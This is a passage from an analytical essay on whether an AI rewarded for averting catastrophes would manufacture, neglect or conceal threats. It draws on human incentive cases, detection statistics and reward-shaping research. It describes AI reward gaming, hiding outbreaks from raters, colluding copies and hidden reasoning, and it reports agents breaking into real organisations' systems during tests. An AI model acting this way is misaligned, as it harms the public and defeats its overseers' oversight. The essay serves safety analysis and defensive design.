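The Russian case closely matches the definition of a manufactured threat. The plants controlled both the production and the destruction of the gas, and the gas was real, so checking that it existed wouldn't have stopped them. The case also involved something close to reward tampering, since the revised plans changed the credit calculation in the same quarter that the waste increased. There may have been some feigning too. For some periods, the monitoring reports for two of the projects showed more HFC-23 entering the incinerator than the plant had generated, which is impossible, and the auditor didn't object.

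The plants faced almost none of the risk that an outbreak AI would have to consider, because incineration reliably destroys the gas. As Yeo explains, the plants destroyed the extra gas, so it did no harm itself. The harm came from the credits, which let the countries that bought them emit more than they otherwise could have.

### Fires, cobras and rats

Firefighters who commit arson take a much bigger risk. In June 2002 a seasonal firefighter in Arizona lit a fire with a match because he wanted to be paid an hourly wage to put it out. He was confident that crews could contain it, but it merged with another fire and burned more than 460,000 acres.

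It is much harder to say how common this is, because the United States has no reliable national count of firefighters who commit arson. Estimates depend largely on convictions and news reports, which miss anyone who was never caught. Many known offenders were volunteers with no wage to gain, and seem to have wanted excitement or praise. The Arizona fire shows that a person can start a disaster to be paid to fight it, but we can learn little from the wider statistics about how strongly pay encourages this.

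The story of the snake breeders is weaker evidence and is best treated as an illustration, like the dog and the beefsteak. It is usually set in colonial Delhi, where British officials pay for dead cobras, and it ends with the breeders releasing their snakes when the payments stop. The German economist Horst Siebert popularised it in his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*, but there seems to be no record from the time that confirms it. A bounty on rats in French colonial Hanoi is much better documented. In 1902 the authorities paid for each rat's tail. The historian Michael Vann found in the colonial records that people cut off tails and let the rats go, and that some bred rats for the bounty.

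### Injuries that nobody reports

No-incident pay closely resembles workplace schemes that reward employees for going without injuries. The US Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) begins with the BP refinery in Texas City, where bonuses depended partly on low injury rates. An explosion there in March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180, and an independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting dangerous conditions. A single refinery isn't enough to separate the effect of that fear from the effect of the bonuses, so the case doesn't show that the bonuses led workers to hide danger.

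GAO estimated from a survey that 22% of American manufacturers offered such rewards in 2010. Among manufacturers that did contract work, the share was 38% where customers had asked to see injury rates before signing, and 13% where they hadn't. Several of the experts GAO interviewed thought the rewards discouraged workers from reporting injuries, particularly when a whole team loses its prize because of one person's injury.

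The research GAO found doesn't confirm this. Of 26 studies of workplace safety, only two tested whether incentives affected the reporting of injuries, and neither found an effect. Only one of those two studied rewards for low injury rates, and it relied on nurses' impressions of how often their colleagues reported injuries. Three other studies found that incentive programmes reduced recorded injuries, but hiding injuries would also lower the recorded number.

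Later studies haven't supported the simple theory that rewarding workers for avoiding injuries makes them report fewer. *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentices anonymously. According to Safety+Health's *Fear of discipline may discourage injury reporting*, it found no relationship between rewards and reporting, but reporting was 50% less frequent where employers disciplined injured workers. A systematic review, *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023), lists rewards for avoiding injury among the factors associated with *more* reporting in the carpenters survey. Across the 20 studies the review covers, between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness. Their many reasons included fear, paperwork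 and the belief that the injury was just part of the job.

Some evidence suggests that rewarding people for having few reported injuries leads them to leave injuries unreported. Safety+Health's *What keeps construction workers from reporting injuries?* describes a survey of 135 construction workers in which 27% admitted to not reporting an injury, and fear of losing a prize was among their reasons. The review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* describes a study of farmers whose insurance premiums gave them a reason to avoid claims. Their injury claims fell, except for injuries that caused 30 or more days of disability. If the farms had become safer, serious injuries would probably have fallen too, so it seems more likely that farmers stopped claiming for injuries small enough to keep quiet about.

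The evidence that people hide harm to avoid punishment is considerably better than the evidence that they hide it to keep a bonus. One explanation is that the punishments are larger, since a prize may be as small as a free lunch, while someone who is disciplined can lose their job. The difference between a bonus and a penalty may not matter for an AI that maximises its total score, because losing a 3-point bonus for having no incidents lowers the score as much as a 3-point fine. The studies of discipline could therefore be as relevant to such an AI as the studies of prizes.

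### From people to AIs

The human cases apply only to AIs that respond to incentives in a similar way. For such an AI, the Russian plants show that premise 4 can be true in practice. A simple scheme was enough because the payment was much larger than the cost and the plants controlled both the creation of the problem and its removal. A grid AI that can cause faults and clear them would have the same kind of control.

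Legal liability works less well on an AI than on a company. A company that breaks the law may lose profit to fines or be shut down, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that companies respond partly by looking for loopholes or for violations that nobody can detect. An AI has no profit to lose unless someone gives it some, and prison would not deter it. A court could fine the developer or the health agency, which would give them a reason to watch the AI, but the fine would affect the AI's choice only if it changed the AI's reward or its chances of staying in service.

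The effect of conscience is harder to judge. Most firefighters would never light a fire for a day's wages, even if they were sure they wouldn't be caught. The plant managers may have felt less guilt about their scheme because they couldn't see any victims. Training can give an AI something that acts like a conscience, as with the model that refused to kill a game character for points. But the Hugging Face agents recognised that their attack was unethical and went ahead anyway.

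The number of copies may be the most important difference. Firefighters differ, and one who turns to arson doesn't change the others. But a developer might install the same outbreak AI in a thousand cities. If the reward makes causing an outbreak the best choice for one copy, it may do so for every copy in similar circumstances. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that copies with the same goals may also collude without being programmed to. One copy could then start an outbreak in a city where another collects the bonus. Each copy would expect its own rescue to work, but hospitals and vaccine stocks that can handle one outbreak may not be enough for fifty at once.

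## Why a manufactured or hidden catastrophe is hard to detect

Premise 5 of the argument is that the overseer would not find out in time to stop the AI from gaining. When the outbreak AI reports a rescue, there is no pandemic to examine, so its claim to the bonus depends on what would have happened without the AI. An accusation that the AI caused a laboratory accident is hard to prove for the same reason. Laboratories have accidents whatever instructions they follow, so the accuser has to show that this one would not have happened anyway.

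### The probability of necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a quantity that measures both claims, the *probability of necessity*. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how much data can reveal about it. Take two events, X and Y, that both happened. The probability of necessity is the probability that Y would not have happened without X:

$$\mathrm{PN} = P(Y_{x'} = \text{false} \mid X = \text{true},\ Y = \text{true}).$$

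Here $Y_{x'}$ is the value Y would have had if X had not happened. The overseer can observe everything to the right of the bar but never the term to its left.

Let X be the AI's rescue attempt and let Y be the fact that no pandemic followed. PN is then the chance that the rescue was needed. Write $y$ and $x$ for the two events happening, and $y'$ and $x'$ for their not happening. If nothing else influences both the attempt and the outcome (statisticians would say there is no *confounding*), Tian and Pearl prove that

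$$\frac{\max[0,\ P(y|x) - P(y|x')]}{P(y|x)} \le \mathrm{PN} \le \frac{\min[P(y|x),\ P(y'|x')]}{P(y|x)}.$$

Suppose that no pandemic follows in 99% of the outbreaks that the AI tackles, and in 30% of the outbreaks that nobody tackles. PN, the probability that a successful rescue was necessary, is then between 69.7% and 70.7%, so about three in ten successful rescues were unnecessary. The 30% figure is hard to obtain because the overseer can measure it only on outbreaks that nobody tried to stop, and no health agency will leave outbreaks alone to collect the data. In practice the figure will come from a forecast, quite possibly one made by the AI itself.

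Now let X be the bad instructions the AI gave a laboratory and Y the outbreak that followed. The lower bound on PN simplifies to $1 - 1/RR$, where $RR$ is the relative risk, the rate of outbreaks with such instructions divided by the rate without them. If outbreaks are twice as common with such instructions, PN is at least 50%, and if they are ten times as common, at least 90%. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a doubled risk as the threshold for legal responsibility, which fits the standard of "more probable than not". But the rate could also double because the agency mostly sends the AI to the most dangerous laboratories, which would have had more outbreaks with any adviser.

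Averages can also make a guilty party look innocent. In Tian and Pearl's invented court case, Mr. A chose to take a drug and died. In a trial that assigned the drug at random, 16 in 1,000 people died with it and 14 in 1,000 without it, a small difference that seems to clear the manufacturer. Outside the trial, half the population chose to take the drug. Two in 1,000 of them died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of the rest, who included the terminally ill. The overall death rate was 15 in 1,000. The trial shows that 14 in 1,000 would have died if nobody had taken the drug, so it caused one extra death per 1,000 people in the whole population. Deaths among those who chose the drug also come to one per 1,000 of the whole population, so it must have killed every one of them, including Mr. A.

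An AI that chooses which laboratory to misadvise is like the patients who chose the drug. It would pick a laboratory where its bad instructions cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen, so a study of the instructions' average effect across laboratories would understate the AI's responsibility.

The probability that an outbreak would not have started without the AI and the probability that it would not have stopped without the AI can both be close to 100%. An auditor who checks only whether the AI was needed to stop the outbreak will approve the AI's bonus.

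### Counting rare events

If the overseer can't settle any single case, the total number of threats might still give the AI away. When threats arise independently and at a steady rate, the *Poisson distribution* gives the chance of each possible total. If the expected number is $\lambda$, the chance of exactly $k$ threats is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

Suppose threats occur naturally once every ten years, and the overseer will accuse the AI only if the number of threats reaches a level that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. The table shows how many years of records the overseer needs for a roughly 80% chance of catching a guilty AI.

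| What the AI does to the rate | Years of records | Threats expected naturally | Threats needed to accuse the AI | Chance of accusing an innocent AI | Chance of accusing the guilty one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles it | 90 | 9 | 15 | 4.1% | 79% |
| Raises it tenfold | 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 3.7% | 80% |

The AI in the three-state model would be caught in less than three years. It provokes a threat every two weeks, while threats arise by themselves only about once every two years. If the AI provoked none, the chance of two threats in the first four weeks would be less than one in a thousand.

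The frequency of catastrophes can therefore expose an AI that causes them often, but not one that causes them only occasionally. An AI that doubles a rate of once in ten years earns only one extra bonus per decade. With the model's discount factor of 0.99 a week, all those extra bonuses together are worth about a fifth of one bonus today, compared with 33 for constant provoking. Counting catastrophes therefore limits what an impatient AI can gain, even if the overseer never catches it. The limit is weaker for an AI that barely discounts the future.

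The calculation also assumes that the overseer knows the natural rate. Suppose the agency's records show three outbreaks in the thirty years before the AI. At the usual 95% confidence level, that is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one outbreak in 48 years to one in three and a half. A doubled rate, one in five years, is well inside that range. The natural rate may also change, for example because a city opens an airport or a research laboratory. The AI can also raise the number of recorded outbreaks without causing any, by finding ones that doctors would previously have missed.

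When an AI is paid for having no incidents, the suspicious sign is too few of them. If incidents naturally occur once every ten years on average, an empty record becomes surprising at the 5% level only after thirty years. Even then, the overseer can't tell from the count whether the AI has been hiding incidents or preventing them.

### An overseer who sees only the log

The AI is often the expert that diagnoses the threat, removes it and writes the report. Whoever pays it is like a driver whose mechanic replaces the brakes and says the old ones were about to fail.

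*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when raters compare records of an AI's behaviour and a developer fits a reward to their choices. The AI sees everything that happens, but the raters see only a log and use it to form a belief about what happened. Training then favours whatever looks best to the raters, given that belief.

Write $G(s)$ for the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ for the value that the raters expect after reading the log. The *overestimation error* is

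$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)).$$

For a policy $\pi$, let $\overline{E}^+(\pi)$ be the average of this error and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. The policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, if

$$\overline{E}^+(\pi) > \overline{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

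The raters overestimate it more and also rate it higher. The definition doesn't require intent, so it covers an AI that hides trouble out of habit.

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install two pieces of software. The second installation can fail, and the agent can suppress the error messages. If the log contains nothing about the second program, the raters don't know whether the agent skipped it or failed and hid the failure. When they think hiding is unlikely, suppressing the errors earns the highest reward. Lang and colleagues calculated how suspicious the raters must be before attempting the installation with errors visible earns more, and in a small simulation the trained agent switched to doing so at exactly the predicted level of suspicion.

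The same reasoning applies to the outbreak AI. Suppose a month without an outbreak is worth 0, an outbreak that the AI reports and the agency contains is worth −10, and an outbreak that the AI conceals is worth −100. If the raters believe that one blank report in twenty conceals an outbreak, they value a blank report at −5. They therefore rate a blank report above an honest report of an outbreak, even when the blank report conceals an outbreak and its true value is −100. The honest report gets the higher rating only if they suspect that more than one blank report in ten conceals an outbreak. A long run of honest reports would lower their suspicion and make the next concealment more rewarding.

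Lang and colleagues also prove that such training can go wrong in only two ways, provided that events fully determine the log. If a policy looks best to the raters but isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the first must show deceptive inflation, *overjustification*, or both. Overjustification means correcting the raters' underestimate of the AI's work in a way that makes the actual results worse. Their example is a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work in great detail, leaving no time to discuss the next steps. Neglecting a threat can also be overjustification. If raters undervalue quiet prevention, an AI can let outbreaks grow until its work becomes visible. The raters then judge the work more accurately, but people fall ill as a result.

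In another of their examples, which is purely mathematical, the policy that looks best hides bad luck that the agent could not control. An AI could therefore learn to conceal outbreaks it did not cause.

One remedy is to give the training procedure information about what the raters can't see. In small experiments, this produced the truly best policy in three of four cases. In the fourth, the raters' choices didn't contain enough information, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. No number of comparisons can therefore reveal how much people mind the suppression.

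The raters in these examples at least have a log that the AI can't simply write for itself. Lang and colleagues leave out AIs that report on their own results, such as one that manages someone's savings and tells them the savings are growing. The outbreak AI files its own incident reports, so its overseer may be worse off than these raters.

### Asking the AI what it knows

Neglect is a special problem because there is no act to trace. An AI that did nothing about six strange cases of pneumonia in March may have missed their importance or may have been waiting for the bonus to grow. Which explanation is right depends on what the AI knew.

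*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of training a machine-learning model to report information it represents internally. Suppose a model learns to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and people use it to choose actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would interfere with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever is happening. The model may well represent this interference internally, because doing so helps it predict what the cameras will show.

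Raters can reward correct answers only when they know the truth. Suppose one model reports what it knows, and another reports what a person would conclude from the sensors. Both get full marks as long as the sensors are accurate. Their answers differ when the sensor readings are misleading, but then the raters can't tell which answer is right.

Researchers have made some progress in finding knowledge inside a model instead of asking the model for it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The researchers fitted *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict the right answer from the numbers inside the network. The probes usually recovered the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one, especially when fitted to the middle layers.

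This is encouraging for the six pneumonia patients' case, since a probe might show that the AI had recognised the danger in March. But the researchers had planted the errors themselves and knew the correct answers. Before trusting a probe to detect concealed outbreaks, an overseer would need known examples to test it on. In 2024 Lang and colleagues still described the general problem as unsolved.

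### Reading the AI's reasoning

In a less technical method, developers have people and other models read the AI's chain of thought. METR and the Hugging Face investigators used this method to learn what models understood about their own misbehaviour. Starting an outbreak and then stopping it would take many steps, and an AI that had to plan them in writing would probably leave evidence of the plan.

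However, incriminating reasoning is stronger evidence than innocent reasoning, because a model's written reasoning may omit some of what influenced its choice, and an AI that acts from habit may not reason about the reward at all. There is also far too much written reasoning for people to read, so other models have to read most of it, and the Hugging Face investigators said their own AI readers were often unreliable. If developers punish suspicious reasoning in training, the model may stop writing it down but keep the motive.

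### How long it took to trace two sets of intrusions

Two cases from 2026 show how long an AI's actions can go unnoticed even when the AI makes no special effort to hide them from its developer. The AI was not acting to earn a bonus for preventing a catastrophe in either case.

The first involved Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, was running exercises in which Claude had to find secret data on a simulated network. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and three versions of Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), the earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic began checking its transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and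 had found all three intrusions by the next day. It disclosed them on 30 July, and two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything.

Evidence of the breaches had existed for about three months when Anthropic looked for it, and finding it took a day. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection before the extra monitoring in July. The transcripts also contained evidence that Claude had wrongly concluded, in two of the four runs that attacked one company, that the company was a deliberate part of the exercise. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that a third model stopped when it concluded that its target was real and unrelated to the exercise.

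The second case took longer. In June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test, and broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It read some files that were not public, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

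| Date (Australian time) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the intrusion, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the responsible agency keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
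| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has the weakness OpenAI described |

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agency's own systems missed the intrusion and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts". Detection is therefore only part of the delay, since whoever detects an AI's action still has to tell the people who can respond.

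An AI that was trying to avoid discovery might take much longer to catch than these delays suggest. But it might also be caught sooner, because the intrusions did little visible damage and nobody had a reason to look for a culprit, whereas an outbreak with thirty patients would bring investigators within days.

Twelve weeks passed between the Medicare intrusion and OpenAI's email. Whether that counts as "in time" depends on the kind of reward. For a scheming AI with a discount factor of 0.99 a week, a penalty twelve weeks away keeps 89% of its weight, so the delay would do little to weaken the deterrent if the AI expected to be penalized eventually. The delay matters more if the reward is a training signal, because by the time the overseer discovers that the April reward was a mistake, the developer may have already trained the model on it and deployed the model.

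### Traces, coincidences and informers

Premise 5 is weakest when the scheme requires actions in the physical world. A real outbreak produces patients and samples, and investigators can compare the samples with a laboratory's stocks. The bad instructions are in the laboratory's inbox, and a technician remembers following them. The AI may control the incident report, but it is unlikely to control all of this evidence. A growing outbreak is also difficult to hide. If six cases double every week, there are more than 6,000 after ten weeks, and by then doctors and pharmacists will have noticed. Harm that spreads slowly or looks like something ordinary is much easier to conceal.

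Independent defenders and investigators can find things that the developer has missed. During the Anthropic tests, one of the Claude models published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's own security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 computers. In the Medicare case, the Australian government started a forensic investigation with help from its signals intelligence agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. These investigators can examine the server themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's account, but they knew to investigate only because OpenAI had reviewed its own records.

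Suspicious coincidences are easier to spot when the same AI works in many places. If it guards a thousand cities, each with a natural rate of one outbreak in ten years, the combined 90 years of records needed to detect a doubled rate accumulate in about 33 days. This requires knowing the natural rate, and it assumes that the outbreaks are independent, which they would not be if the disease spread between cities. Even so, a developer who installs many copies and pools their records has a much better chance than a single city of catching an AI that causes outbreaks only occasionally.

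An overseer can also look for coincidences within each rescue. Suppose the overseer begins with odds of 1 to 999 that an AI guarding a computer network manufactures its threats. The overseer then finds that, in three rescues in a row, the AI wrote the repair before the attack appeared. If an honest AI does this in one rescue out of fifty and a dishonest one does it every time, three such rescues multiply the odds by $50^3 = 125{,}000$, to about 125 to 1 in favour of guilt. The calculation would be badly wrong for an honest AI that is good at foreseeing weaknesses, because it would often have a repair ready. The overseer should therefore check how many repairs the AI also wrote for attacks that never came.

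A coincidence of this kind exposed the Russian chemical plants, whose waste increased in the same quarter that it became profitable. Researchers published this finding in 2015, about four years after the increase, and by then the plants had already received their credits.

Informers might expose a scheme faster. If fifty people know about it and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. Fifty copies of the same AI offer much less protection because they are likely to make similar choices in similar circumstances. If they all decide alike, the chance of a report stays at 5%. The Hugging Face agents were also generally inclined to help one another. An overseer would probably have a better chance of getting a report from the technicians who carry out the AI's instructions, or from a different developer's AI that has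 no share in the bonus.

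## Rewards that remove the gain from creating a threat

An overseer who can't reliably catch an AI creating a threat can try to make the threat unprofitable instead. Several proposed reward designs might do this, but researchers developed them for other problems, such as AIs breaking vases or manipulating users, so applying them to rescue bonuses takes some extrapolation.

### Charging for the threat

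A rescue bonus, like the bicycle agent's reward, pays for progress without charging for setbacks. The theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 describes a repair. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*. Each time the world moves from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This addition is called *potential-based shaping*, and according to the theorem it never changes which policies are best. To see why, add up everything the agent collects from it, discounting later amounts as usual:

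$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. This requires that the potentials are bounded, that $\gamma$ is below 1, and that any state where the process ends has a potential of 0. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if an extra reward for moving between states doesn't have this form, it changes the best policy in some environment.

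For the outbreak AI in the three-state model, let the potential be $-b$ in Threat and 0 in Quiet and Disaster. The AI then loses $\gamma b$ when it enters Threat and gains $b$ when it leaves. With $b = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an AI that provokes a threat loses 0.99 this week and gets 1 next week, which is worth 0.99 today, so the bonus only offsets the loss. This reduces the value of provoking from 33 to exactly 0, and the value of waiting from 0.96 to exactly 0.

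The AI loses the same amount for every outbreak, no matter who started it, so the overseer doesn't have to find out. Copies of the AI can't get around this rule by starting outbreaks in one another's cities, as long as the copy that receives a city's bonus also loses the set amount for each outbreak there.

Shaping can also deal with neglect if the potential falls as an outbreak grows. Suppose six recorded cases have a potential of −1 and four hundred have a potential of −20. An AI that ends the outbreak at six cases gets 1. If it lets the outbreak reach four hundred over the next week, it loses 0.99 × 20 − 1 = 18.8. It then gets 20 for ending the outbreak, which is worth 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 today, so its total is again 1.

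Faking a threat earns the AI nothing either, because it loses reward when it reports the imaginary outbreak and regains the same amount when it reports the rescue. This works only if every such gain has a matching loss. If one system logs outbreaks and another logs rescues, an AI that keeps an outbreak out of the first log could still earn the full bonus for a rescue recorded in the second. An outbreak missing from both logs doesn't change the AI's reward, so shaping does nothing about concealed catastrophes.

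Shaping also can't give an AI a reason to prevent a disaster, because it leaves the best policies unchanged. That reason has to come from the underlying reward. Without an underlying reward, the AI in the model has no reason to attempt a rescue. It even gets its deposit back after a Disaster, because the potential there is 0 and moving from Threat to Disaster therefore gives a reward of $b$.

An overseer would presumably refuse to refund the deposit after a failed rescue. Keeping it is equivalent to shaping plus a penalty of $b$ for Disaster. With $b = 1$, waiting is worth about −0.01 and provoking about −0.33, so the AI waits. In the original model, the penalty had to exceed 99 times the bonus before the AI stopped provoking. Here any penalty is enough, because the bonus no longer gives the AI a reason to provoke. But if the penalty is small, the AI wouldn't attempt a rescue that took more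 effort than the penalty was worth. The bonus is still useful in training, where Disasters are rare, because it gives the AI feedback within a week of a rescue.

The cancellation is exact only if the overseer uses the AI's own discount factor. If the overseer assumes 0.99 and the AI doesn't discount at all, the AI gains 0.01 from each threat it provokes. The overseer can prevent this by charging the full $b$ when a threat appears, but then an AI that does discount loses a little on every threat it honestly reports, which gives it a small reason to hide threats.

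A more general weakness of a charge that depends on the record is that the AI could learn to keep outbreaks off the record instead of preventing them. The post *Reward Function Design* points out that a penalty for lying and stealing looks the same as a penalty for getting caught at it. It predicts that a capable AI will learn to avoid getting caught, because sufficiently sneaky misbehaviour goes unpunished. It argues that this problem affects any reward that depends only on visible behaviour, including almost every reward in the research literature. The post proposes a reward that also depends on the AI's internal state, as it suggests human social instincts do, but gives no complete design.

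### Paying for the difference the AI made

The overseer could reward the AI for how much better things turned out than they would have without it, instead of penalizing it for every threat. The result depends on the baseline used for comparison.

Suppose a disaster is worth −100, nothing else matters, and a threat always becomes a disaster if nobody acts. Over two weeks that begin in Quiet, a threat may arise in the first week, and the AI can stop it in the second.

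| What the AI does | Expected loss from disaster | Expected pay if the baseline starts just before the rescue | Expected pay if the baseline is two weeks without the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waits, and stops a threat if one arises | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Provokes a threat and stops it | 1 | 99 | 0 |

Both baselines give the honest AI the same reward, but they differ for an AI that provokes a threat. The later baseline is set after the outbreak has begun. The loss would be 100 without a rescue and averages 1 with one, so the AI earns 99 whether or not it started the outbreak. The earlier baseline includes only the natural risk, a 1% chance of losing 100, which is an average loss of 1. The AI has replaced that risk with another that also has an average loss of 1, so it earns nothing.

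With the earlier baseline, the AI doesn't gain from neglect either. Its actions can't change how bad the imagined outbreak without it would be, so it earns most by keeping the real one small. Faking an outbreak earns it nothing as long as the overseer rewards it for what happened in the city and not for reported rescues. The AI can still gain by hiding a disaster, because a hidden disaster looks the same to the overseer as a prevented one.

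Once the AI is there, the overseer can't observe two weeks without it and has to estimate the natural rate of outbreaks. In the earlier example with thirty years of records, the highest plausible rate was almost 14 times the lowest, so the correct payment for preventing every outbreak would be uncertain by the same factor. Updating the estimate from recent records is risky, because the AI could cause outbreaks in order to raise the baseline for its later pay, much as some refrigerant plants increased production while the carbon-credit scheme was setting their baselines.

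#### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested different baselines on simple learning agents in small grid worlds. They wanted agents to do a task without needless damage, so each agent received

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the world has moved away from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

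In one world, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards the end of the belt, where it will break. The agent earns 50 for rescuing the vase by taking it off. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never done anything, some versions of the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counted as a change and incurred a penalty at every step. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour *offsetting*. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on a scale from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the desired one, so the reward alone didn't cause offsetting.

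An AI that manages outbreaks under this penalty might contain a disease, collect its bonus and then let the disease spread again, because it is penalised for keeping a city healthy that would have been sick without it. The payment in the table above avoids this by counting a healthy city in the AI's favour.

Using the world's starting state as the baseline caused a different problem. In another grid world, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent only has to reach a certain square. With two of the three measures of change, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. An outbreak AI whose baseline was the city's condition on the AI's first day might similarly obstruct changes people want, such as a new airport.

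The baseline that worked best compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that moment. It penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it, so the agent has no reason to undo the change later. In the experiments this prevented both the offsetting and the interference with the sushi. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing at that moment would not have saved it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulations in which the agent does nothing from then on, one with its latest action and one without. An overseer would need a similar forecast to penalize the AI for bad laboratory instructions in the week it sends them, before anyone falls ill.

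If the overseer had such forecasts, and rewarded improvements as well as penalizing damage, this baseline would be another case of potential-based shaping. A state's potential would be the value the overseer expects if the AI does nothing from then on. Provoking a threat would lower the potential, and the later rescue could only restore it.

The experiments gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, which no health agency has. Doing nothing can also be a bad standard for comparison, as it was for the robot carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. The same would apply to a grid AI that a city can't manage without, since almost anything it did would be better than stopping. If it were also paid for the difference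 between its results and what would happen if it stopped, it would gain by making the city more dependent on it.

### Harm to people who would have been fine

Paying for the overall difference lets an AI make up for harm in one place by doing good in another. In the table, the AI that provokes a threat earns 0, the same as if it did nothing. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson define harm in a way that separates it from benefit.

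In their example, a disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so their outcome statistics are identical. But doctors prefer treatment 1, because everyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway. Half of the 20% who die from treatment 2 would have survived untreated.

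The definition compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action $\bar a$, here no treatment. In a situation $x$ where action $a$ led to outcome $y$, the harm is

$$h(a, x, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\ \max\{0,\ U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}.$$

$U$ is how good an outcome is for the person affected, and $y^*$ ranges over the outcomes the default might have produced. Because of the maximum, only losses count. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Benefit is defined the same way with the subtraction reversed, and benefit minus harm equals the overall difference from the default. That difference is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2). An agent can then maximise $U - \lambda h$, where a positive $\lambda$ gives avoiding harm more weight than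 doing an equal amount of good.

For the two weeks in the table, with a world without the AI as the default, this gives provoking a benefit of 0.99 and a harm of 0.99, assuming that the rescue's success is independent of whether a natural outbreak was on its way. The benefit comes from natural disasters that the AI happened to prevent, and the harm from disasters that occurred only because of the AI. With any positive $\lambda$, provoking is worse than doing nothing. Counting the patients who fall ill before a successful rescue would make it worse still.

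A second example from Richens and colleagues shows how this differs from disliking bad outcomes. An AI assistant manages a risky investment for Alice and finds a trade that would add $10 to her return with certainty. An assistant that dislikes variable returns never makes the trade, however cautious it is, and if it is cautious enough, it shrinks or cancels her investment. It treats every loss as its own doing, even those from ordinary market movements. A flat penalty for Disaster has a similar fault because it penalizes the AI for natural outbreaks that it honestly tried to stop.

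The choice of default largely determines whether the definition covers neglect. If the default is to do nothing, an AI that stays silent about six cases of pneumonia has followed the default, so by the definition it has caused no harm. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing negligent medical decisions with standard clinical practice instead. By that standard, the silent AI has harmed everyone who fell ill after a competent agency would have raised the alarm.

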